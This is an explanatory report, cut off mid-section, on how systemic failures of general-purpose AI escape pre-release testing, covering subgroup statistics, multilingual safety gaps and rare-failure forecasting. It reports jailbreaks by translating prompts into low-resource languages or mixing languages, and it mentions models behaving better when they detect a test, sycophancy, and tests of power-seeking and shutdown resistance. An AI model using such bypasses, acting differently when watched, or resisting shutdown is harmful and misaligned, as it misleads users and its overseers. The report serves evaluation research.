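# Hidden systemic failures in general-purpose AI and how to find them before deployment

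## What makes a failure systemic and what keeps it hidden

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, from explaining a blood test to writing software, and companies build it into many products. People in the field call the most capable ones frontier models. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for a model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to particular uses. They also noted that every adapted model inherits the defects of the model underneath. A single flaw can therefore turn up in both a tutoring program and a legal search tool.

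Five years later, a great many people use these models directly. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's assistant had reached a billion monthly users by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The two figures cover different periods, and many people must be counted in both. OpenAI's products also reach 2.5 million businesses, Friar (2026) wrote for the company in *The Work Now Within Reach*. She described one investment in model research as supporting many products, including ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and whatever outside developers build on OpenAI's programming interface.

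AI use remains uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* shows that ChatGPT use has had its fastest relative growth since July 2023 in Africa and Asia.

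### Tests and failure rates

Developers have a few standard ways to check a new model. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that stay the same for every model. In red teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for inputs that make the model misbehave. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of real users and compares the results, so some of the public uses the new version before the developer has any results.

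Such tests often produce a failure rate, the share of responses, conversations or users in which a defined failure occurs. The rate depends heavily on which of these the tester counts. If 0.1% of responses fail, independently of one another, then about 2% of 20-response conversations (1 − 0.999²⁰) will contain at least one failure.

Any test covers only a sample, so the failure rate it measures is an estimate. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. For a measured failure rate p in a sample of n responses, the interval is approximately p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). If 50 of 1,000 responses fail, the estimate is 5% and the interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. If 500 of 10,000 fail, the interval narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4%. The approximation is unreliable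 when a test finds very few failures or none.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is valid only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, and benchmark questions rarely are. A benchmark of English exam questions can produce a narrow interval around an estimate that is of little use for predicting how a model will answer a parent who asks in Hausa about a child's fever. A low failure rate can still affect many people. A failure that affects one in 100,000 users each week would affect 12,000 of 1.2 billion weekly users.

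### What "systemic" means in law, in finance and here

The European Union's AI Act made "systemic risk" a legal term for AI. *AI Act Documents* reproduces the text, which defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many downstream systems. A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. It significantly affects the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale along the value chain, from a model's developer through the firms that build on the model to the people who use their products.

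Extra legal duties depend on this definition, but it leaves much open, including how much impact is significant. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it, and makes systemic risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category".

Bankers used the term "systemic" before it was applied to AI. *Systemic Risk*, from the International Association of Deposit Insurers, defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* traces this wording to a report that the International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies prepared for the G20. The Croatian National Bank's *Systemic risks* (2024) gives the European Central Bank's definition instead,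 in which instability spreads so widely that the financial system stops working properly and growth and welfare suffer.

In finance, systemic failures spread mainly through links between institutions. When one bank cannot repay its loans, its lenders run short and sell assets, prices fall, and banks that had nothing to do with the first one get into trouble. Systemic risk in the AI Act's sense can instead spread from one model to everything that depends on it. A million unconnected users can each receive the same bad advice in private, without one user's mistake causing another's.

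*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) identifies 50 sources of systemic risk and 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The paper uses the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and draws on a search of three databases for English-language work that paired AI with phrases such as "systemic risk", "societal harm" or "existential risk". The search returned 1,781 documents. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, discussed their disagreements and kept 86. The sources and categories come from a rapid review of those 86 documents, with fuller coding still to be done.

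The categories are listed alphabetically, and Uuk and colleagues explicitly did not judge how plausible any of these risks is. Their taxonomy covers what academics have written about. The search terms made loss of control almost certain to appear, so its inclusion is not evidence that it is likely. Several categories also have little to do with failure. A model could answer every question perfectly and still use a lot of electricity or give its owner a lot of power.

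A systemic failure is a fault in a model's behaviour whose combined effect harms a society, an institution or a large part of a population, and not only single users. It does not require the high-impact capabilities described in the AI Act. A mediocre model with a hundred million users can cause this kind of harm by giving bad medical advice.

### Four ways to stay out of sight

A hidden failure is one that tests before release do not reveal, though it is already present in the model or in the way people will use it. A failure can stay hidden in four ways, which often occur together.

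Sometimes a failure affects only one group of users, who share a trait that changes how the model serves them, such as a language, an age, an illness or a crisis. Averaging results across all users then makes the failure hard to see. If a group supplies 1% of the test prompts and the model fails on half of them, the overall failure rate rises by half a percentage point, which looks like noise. Language is the clearest example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and that prompts in those languages can sometimes bypass safeguards.

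A test may also be too small to catch a rare failure. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of containing no instance of it.

Some errors are also common to many systems. Two testers who each examine a different hiring tool may both find that it wrongly rejects a few percent of applicants. Neither learns whether the two tools reject the same people, which matters to an applicant who is looking for any job at all. Buying from a different developer may not prevent shared errors, since evidence reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that separately built models process information in similar ways.

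Finally, harm may emerge only over time or across many users. A single flattering reply is fairly harmless, but the thousandth in a row may be less so. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out that one AI-written comment to a government agency may do no damage, while millions can clog the channel through which the public takes part.

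A teenager in a mental health crisis who writes to a chatbot in a minority language every night for months falls under at least three of these headings. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make failures under any of them harder to find, because a model that behaves better under test will show even a common fault less often than it would in deployment.

### Neighbouring problems and hard cases

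Whether a failure is systemic depends on the combined harm it does. A bug that logs out all of a chatbot's users for an hour affects everyone at once, but it isn't systemic because it only annoys them until they log in again. Marking down one job applicant because of her surname wrongs her, but a model's bias becomes systemic when the pattern keeps a large part of a population out of work or corrupts the way an institution chooses people.

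Systemic failure differs from deliberate misuse in what the user intends. A fraudster who gets a model to write convincing scam letters intends harm, and the model does what he wants. In a systemic failure, the users have ordinary purposes and the model serves them badly. Systemic failure also doesn't require loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The developer of a systemically failing model can switch it off at any time, and might well do so if anyone there knew about the failure.

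That international review sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A systemic failure spans the last two categories, because it begins as a malfunction and ends up affecting society.

We can test the definition on a wrong answer that a model gives to a million people. If the answer is the year of a medieval battle, the error doesn't harm any society. If it is about how to register to vote, the effect depends on where those people live. A million people scattered across the world are less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and the error probably wouldn't change any election. But if they all live in one mid-sized country that votes next month, it could change who governs that country.

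Variety among small errors gives some protection, because errors in random directions largely cancel. A million errors of size s with random signs typically add up to around s × √1,000,000, or 1,000 s, whereas a million errors in the same direction add up to 1,000,000 s. A model that values every house a little too high may therefore move the market, while one that values some too high and others too low leaves it about where it was. But some harms, such as wasted time, don't cancel, and variety doesn't stop them from accumulating in one place. If each error wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, a million of them waste about 167,000 hours, whichever way they point. Spread over a billion people, that is a nuisance. If the clerks of a single court system have to absorb it, that is close to a hundred years of full-time work, and the courts may stop functioning.

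The phrase "a large part of a population" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which population. Iceland has about 400,000 inhabitants. If they all used ChatGPT each week, they would make up roughly 0.03% of its users. A serious fault that appears only in Icelandic counts as systemic, because it could harm a whole society while barely changing a global average.

The most awkward case is one in which every individual output is acceptable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a public consultation that verifies everyone's identity, so nobody can cheat. People use AI to help write their submissions, which all become fluent and well organised. Officials used to treat those qualities as a rough sign of the effort and knowledge behind a letter, so they now misread the public. A reasonable test of whether the model has failed is whether changing its behaviour would reduce the harm.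 If the model nudges thousands of different people towards the same opinion, changing it would help, and the fault lies in the pattern of its outputs. If the only trouble is that good letters have become easy to write, changing the model won't help, and the remedy is up to the agency. The working draft similarly distinguishes risks that persist however well a model behaves from risks that come from the methods developers use to make it safe and agreeable.

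### The argument for looking before release

The case for finding hidden systemic failures before a model is released, rather than waiting for them to cause damage, rests on four premises. It matters which one a person rejects. For example, someone who accepts the first three but doubts the fourth should want to spend the money on monitoring models after release.

1. A few models serve very large and varied populations. The user counts make this look obvious, but what they count is customers of a product. "ChatGPT" is a name for several models in several versions, with settings and memories that differ from one user to the next, and firms that build on a model add instructions and filters of their own. The strongest doubt is whether people who share a brand really share its faults. A given failure may reach far fewer than a billion of them.

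2. Some failures of these models do not show in tests that score single responses on average prompts. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* bears this out. Models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Yet the researchers did find those errors, and they found them by testing. The doubt, then, is whether the fault lies with this type of test at all, or only with a poor choice of questions, which would be much easier to put right.

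3. Some of these failures are large enough to harm a society. Here the evidence is thinnest. On the idea that many small losses of personal autonomy could add up and cross some threshold for society as a whole, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the possibility "highly speculative" and adds that methods to detect or measure such effects are lacking. Societies also absorb a great many errors. People ask a second person, pharmacists query odd prescriptions, newspapers print corrections. A sceptic can fairly ask for one clear case in which a model's faults got past all that and did damage on the scale of a society.

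4. Testing before release can reveal enough of these failures, at a bearable cost, to change decisions. The trouble is that some of the harm does not exist yet on the day before release, because it takes millions of users and months of use to produce it. A test can only imitate those conditions, and nobody knows in advance how good the imitation is. A developer with a rival about to launch may not hold back a finished model on the strength of a simulation.

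## Failures confined to some groups of users

Simple arithmetic shows how little a small group can move a model's overall failure rate. Suppose that every user belongs to exactly one of k groups. If group g makes up a share w_g of the users, and the failure reaches a share f_g of that group, the overall rate is

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

If a group makes up 1% of users and encounters a failure 20% of the time, while everyone else encounters it 2% of the time, the overall failure rate is (0.01 × 20%) + (0.99 × 2%) = 2.18%. A model that served the group as well as everyone else would have a rate of 2%. A test of 1,000 random users is too small to distinguish the two models, because its 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 percentage points either side of the estimate.

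Separating out the group's results after the same test doesn't help much, because a random sample of 1,000 users contains only about ten of its members. On average two of the ten will meet the failure, but there is an 11% chance that none will and a 32% chance that three or more will. To measure the group's rate to within 5 points, a tester needs 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246 members, or about 250. A random sample would need about 25,000 users to include that many, while a tester who can recruit from the group directly needs only 250.

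Testing 50 people from the right group can reveal a serious problem, but it can't measure the failure rate precisely. If the system fails for 2% of the group, a test of 50 members will find five or more failures only about once in 300 tries. If it fails for 20%, the test will find that many 98% of the time.

The number of people needed for testing grows quickly when traits are combined. Dividing users by 50 languages, four age bands and whether they are in a crisis gives 400 groups, and testing 250 people in each takes 100,000 people. Testing that many groups also produces false alarms by chance, since about 20 of 400 valid 95% confidence intervals will miss the true rate. So a developer has to choose which groups to test, and it can't choose a group that none of its staff has thought of.

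### Groups that nobody recorded

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the presence of unrecognised subsets in a dataset "hidden stratification". One of their examples is a program that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

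A radiologist then reviewed the cases the program had missed. Many lacked a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one, which came from the untreated patients who are in danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so treated patients dominated the average.

An expert found this group by reviewing the program's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the images by the program's internal representation of them. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. It did little to separate the groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

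Researchers in medical imaging still struggle to find failures confined to some groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter in the clinic don't always match the metadata developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to doubt clustering as well. Training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variables, such as the details of how a scanner took the image. If those details cause the errors, the network's internal representation may retain little information about them.

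Chatbots raise a version of the same problem, because a message may not reveal which group its writer belongs to. Someone asking about sleeping pills may not mention being 14, or being 80 and taking five other medicines, or being in the middle of a manic episode. Evaluators can split old chat logs by language, which is visible in the text, but not by most illnesses and disabilities unless users mention them.

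### Equal scores, different models

Two models can also earn the same score on a test but treat an untested group quite differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) traced this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data of the kind it trained on, much as the equation x + y = 10 has many equally valid solutions.

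Arbitrary details then determine which model the developer gets. An example is the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such details and checked that their ordinary test scores matched. They then put the models through stress tests, some of which split the results by subgroup. The models performed differently on the stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

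Some models trained on the same data showed the defect and others didn't, so misleading training data alone can't explain it. This suggests that a developer can often have a model that works well for the group without giving up any average performance. But the developer has to test for the behaviour to know whether it has such a model, and probably has to test again after each retraining, because the new model may behave differently.

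### A target that means different things in different groups

Even splitting the results by group won't reveal a failure if the score means something different in each group. The best-known case involves a narrow prediction algorithm in American health care, not a general-purpose model. Hospitals and insurers use such algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, these algorithms cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

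In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, predictions and outcomes of one widely used product for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the risk score automatically became candidates for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of the automatic candidates from 17.7% to 46.5%.

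The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. A developer who split the test results by race would have found almost nothing wrong, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

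Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three algorithms in the same way but with different targets. All three predicted total costs, avoidable costs and flare-ups of chronic conditions reasonably well. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients. When the target combined cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. The manufacturer evidently had data that could have exposed the problem, and only needed to think of comparing the score with health instead of cost.

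Chatbots may be open to a similar mistake, because developers tune them partly on people's ratings of their answers. A high rating from a nurse probably means that the medical advice is right, but a high rating from a frightened patient may mean that it is comforting. If so, the model will appear to serve both of them well in a test that uses the same ratings.

### Safety training and language

Researchers looking for differences between groups of users have studied language most. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. Low-resource languages are those for which developers have little training text. English dominates both the first stage of training and the later stage, in which developers teach a model what to refuse. The review attributes weak safety in low-resource languages to several causes, including thin coverage in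 the first stage and a shortage of native speakers' judgements for the later one.

In 2023, researchers translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and got past the refusals of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% in high-resource languages. Another team found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages. Such results encouraged people to expect that the rarer the language, the less safe the model. Harm can also occur without an attacker. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 example in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people.

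*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), shows that the rule is too simple. They gave 16 models from five families 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages ranging from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, giving 1.9 million responses. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each response was safe, and agreed with two human evaluators on 93% to 97% of a sample.

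The usual summary of such data is the jailbreak rate, the share of responses in which the model gives harmful help that it ought to refuse. A high rate in Thai could mean that the model is careless in general, that Thai is hard for every model, or that a few requests changed their meaning in translation. To separate these possibilities, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it separates the ability of pupils from the difficulty of questions. Their version is

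P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely.
- δ is how much that tendency changes when the model works in a particular language instead of English.
- β is how difficult the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty that a language adds for all models and requests.
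- τ is the extra difficulty of one request in one language, after allowing for everything else.
- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If α is 1 and ability exceeds difficulty by 2, the response is safe 88% of the time. A τ of 2 would cancel that advantage and lower the figure to 50%. To separate the effects of γ and τ, Zhang and colleagues used the 40 requests with the most similar results across languages as anchors and held their τ close to zero.

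### Why some models were weakest in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. The split between families is striking.

| Model family | Configurations | Jailbreak rate over all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
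| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

Grok's configurations gave harmful help in 22.0% of their English responses and 12.3% of their Bengali ones. For the configurations that answered without first reasoning step by step, the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the reversal had a more mundane explanation. A model that can't read Bengali might look safe because it can't give a useful answer, but only 2.2% of Grok's responses in the audited languages showed incomprehension. After correcting for these, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than the low-resource languages. Poor translation might also have weakened the requests, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

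The worst mistranslations, by contrast, seem to have made models look less safe outside English. In the Bengali version, a request to hot-wire a car became a question about warming one up. Even innocent help with that question could count as a failure if it was judged as an answer to the English original.

The reversal also appeared in a second set of requests, again in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed it, and eight GPT configurations now did. The finding that some models are weakest in English therefore seems reliable, but which models these are seems to depend on the questions. The count of 22 also overstates the breadth of the evidence, because it includes the same model under several settings. Counting each underlying model once gives 6 of 16. Most of the six are the cheaper models in their families, and none is among today's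 strongest.

Zhang and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, but they suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. Tuning a model to be obliging in English may also have less effect on its behavior in Bengali, but nobody has tested this.

The study also gives a recent example of nearly equal scores hiding differences between groups. Among pairs of different models whose overall jailbreak rates were within 1% of each other, δ differed by an average of 0.377, about seven times the gap between two settings of the same model. For a request with an average α, that gap is enough to lower the share of safe responses from 88% to 73%. Because the models were separate products and not retrained copies of one model, this isn't strictly underspecification, but comparing only overall rates misleads a buyer in the same way.

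### Where rarer languages still do worse

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six fairly small models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The tests covered 38 languages and 33 topics. For each prompt, the researchers wrote one reply that went along with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They then recorded which reply the model assigned a higher probability per token (the fragments of text that models read and write).

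All six models were more sycophantic in languages almost absent from safety training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource ones. The gap ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. The gap was no smaller on dangerous topics. For one model, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on topics such as illegal activities.

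Yet in the middle tier, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, Sarvam-M did slightly better than in high-resource languages, and Gemma 3 12B did less than a point worse. Shah and colleagues credit training aimed at those languages. If they are right, a model's performance in a language depends less on the number of speakers or web pages than on whether the developer trained the model for that language.

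The models did not write any replies themselves. A reply that agrees with a user may also repeat more of the user's words, which could lead a model with poor Khmer to assign it a higher probability. The results are therefore good evidence that these models treat Khmer differently, but weaker evidence of what they would tell a Cambodian user.

English results are thus a poor guide to other languages in both directions. But testers can use results from several languages to help predict safety in a new one. When Zhang and colleagues fitted their statistical model without any data from one language, it predicted which responses in that language would be safe with an AUC of 0.875. A developer could use such predictions to decide where its 250 speakers of a language would be most useful.

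### Dialects and mixed speech

Differences within a language get less attention than differences between languages. Many people switch between two languages within a sentence, and this is ordinary in much of Africa. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which mixing languages within a prompt got past the safeguards of GPT-4 up to 40% of the time and those of the older GPT-3.5 up to 67%. Testers who write each prompt in a single standard language will miss this failure.

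Local data can help, as another 2025 study in the same review found with Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. A small content filter trained on Singlish and on categories of harm specific to Singapore beat commercial filters across 17 benchmarks. Adding naively translated training data made the filter worse. Translating an English test set carries a similar risk, because the translation may not include what people in Singapore find harmful or how they express it.

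Systems that take spoken input can also fail for users with particular accents or dialects. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) cite a 2020 finding that speech recognition systems consistently did worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A voice assistant that mishears a symptom can give bad advice even if its language model is flawless, and testing with typed questions won't reveal the problem.

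### Unfair, or systemic?

A failure confined to a small group of users can be unfair without being systemic. Laws against discrimination already deal with unfairness, and the word "systemic" stops being useful if it covers every disparity. A model that gives Welsh speakers worse chess advice treats them unfairly, but this doesn't harm society as a whole. Even a grave failure may not be systemic. If a model gives bad advice to people with a rare disease who are scattered over fifty countries and all have specialists to ask, that is a strong reason to fix the model, but the failure doesn't threaten any institution or large population.

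A failure confined to one group of users is still systemic when that group is a society in its own right, as Icelandic speakers are. A failure confined to Khmer would affect Cambodia's schools, clinics and elections.

Dependence on one service can have the same effect in a much smaller group. Suppose a health ministry replaces its Hausa-speaking telephone nurses with a single chatbot. Callers with no other source of advice then lose the second opinion that would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

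Human review also gives less protection than one might expect. In the American health-care case, doctors could review patients whose scores fell below the automatic threshold, and their judgement influenced who was enrolled. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the sickest among them had been chosen. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

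The harm from a model's errors can grow when institutions use it. Raman and colleagues distinguish harm at the level of the model, the system around it and society. For example, a speech recognition model that mistranscribes one dialect has a fault at the model level. Once a court uses it to make transcripts, the errors enter the official record and may affect judgments. If many courts do so, a whole community may have worse access to justice, even though no single transcript looks disastrous.

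The health-care algorithm counts as a systemic failure because it affected millions of patients, steered care away from a large part of the population, and went unnoticed by both its manufacturer and the doctors. It is about as close as the evidence comes to the clear case a sceptic would ask for. However, it was not a general-purpose model, and the researchers measured who qualified for extra help, not how many people fell ill or died because they didn't get it.

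Regulators may be slow to notice the next such case. According to Raman and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI prioritizes "serious incidents and malfunctions" over the aggregate effects of bias. If a patient is never offered extra care, nobody would report that as an incident.

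## Failures too rare for a small test to meet

Recruiting the right people for a test doesn't help if the failure is so rare that none of them meets it. The usual 95% confidence interval doesn't help either, because it shrinks to zero width when a test finds no failures, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails.

Statisticians handle this case differently. Suppose that a model fails on a share p of responses, and that each response is independent of the others. A test of n responses then has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding no failure. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

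(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in n responses, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n for the failure rate. After 1,000 clean responses, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3 million failures in a billion messages. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean responses.

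Medical researchers have discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. It also applies to subgroups. If 250 Hausa speakers try a chatbot and none encounters a particular failure, that failure could still affect up to 1.2% of Hausa speakers.

Reports on AI models also include tests that found no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 test runs. By the rule of three, the model could still misgrade as often as about once in 930 runs.

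If each response independently has a chance p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in a million responses, this is 0.1% in a test of 1,000 responses, 63% in a million and practically 100% in a billion, which would contain about 1,000 failures.

Measuring such a low failure rate takes even more responses than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate requires about 10 million responses.

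### Forecasting the worst prompt

A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that any one answer to it shows a specified behaviour.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful help with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave harmful help at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

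A clean test can therefore contain information about failures that haven't happened yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to forecast how high elicitation probabilities will go when a model receives many more prompts. Their method has five steps.

1. Take a test set of m prompts and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
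2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Rank the scores, and estimate the share S of all prompts that score at least as high as each one. For the i-th highest score, this is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score, and turn it back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

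Suppose that the top 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have a probability of at least 0.5%. The corresponding scores are −1.933 and −1.667, so the score rises by about 0.265 each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The worst of 100,000 prompts is 100 times rarer than the top 0.1%, so its score is about −1.667 + 2 × 0.265 = −1.137, or a probability of about 4.4%. A developer whose riskiest test prompt produced the failure once in 200 tries should therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 prompts in real use to produce it about once in 23 tries.

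Taking the logarithm twice keeps the forecast below 100%. In this example the probability rose fivefold between the two points. Repeating that increase would give 12.5% for the worst of 100,000 prompts and an impossible 312.5% for the worst of 10 million.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose tail gives a straight line in step 4. They offer some reasons for this assumption, but its main support is the accuracy of the forecasts.

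### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues calculated how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to give a particular harmful reply. They then used small test sets to forecast results on much larger sets of prompts.

The straight-line method was compared with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set and so depends mostly on ordinary prompts. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

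| Forecast | Test prompts | Prompts in simulated use | Error of straight line | Error of log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 100–1,000 | – | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the straight-line forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude as the test sets grew from 100 prompts to 1,000.

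A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it gives a developer false confidence. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal baseline's were too low 72% of the time.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny and excludes every rewording of the same advice. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key information. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

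They also tried prompts that did not come from an attacker. A model wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those a business might give its AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under them. Some questions tested whether it would seek power or resist a shutdown. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

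A developer could use such forecasts to decide where to look harder. In one experiment, researchers used the forecasts to choose which of two models would find the more dangerous prompts for the same money. The choice was right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when it made a difference of more than a factor of 100.

None of the forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in prompts, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Extending the line in the worked example to a billion prompts would give 34% for the worst one, but these experiments don't show whether the line stays straight that far.

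### Making rare failures common enough to count

A tester can also collect samples where failures are common and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If x is a possible response, P(x) its probability under the real model and Q(x) its probability under the model that the tester samples from, then

failure rate = average over samples from Q of [P(x)/Q(x) × F(x)]

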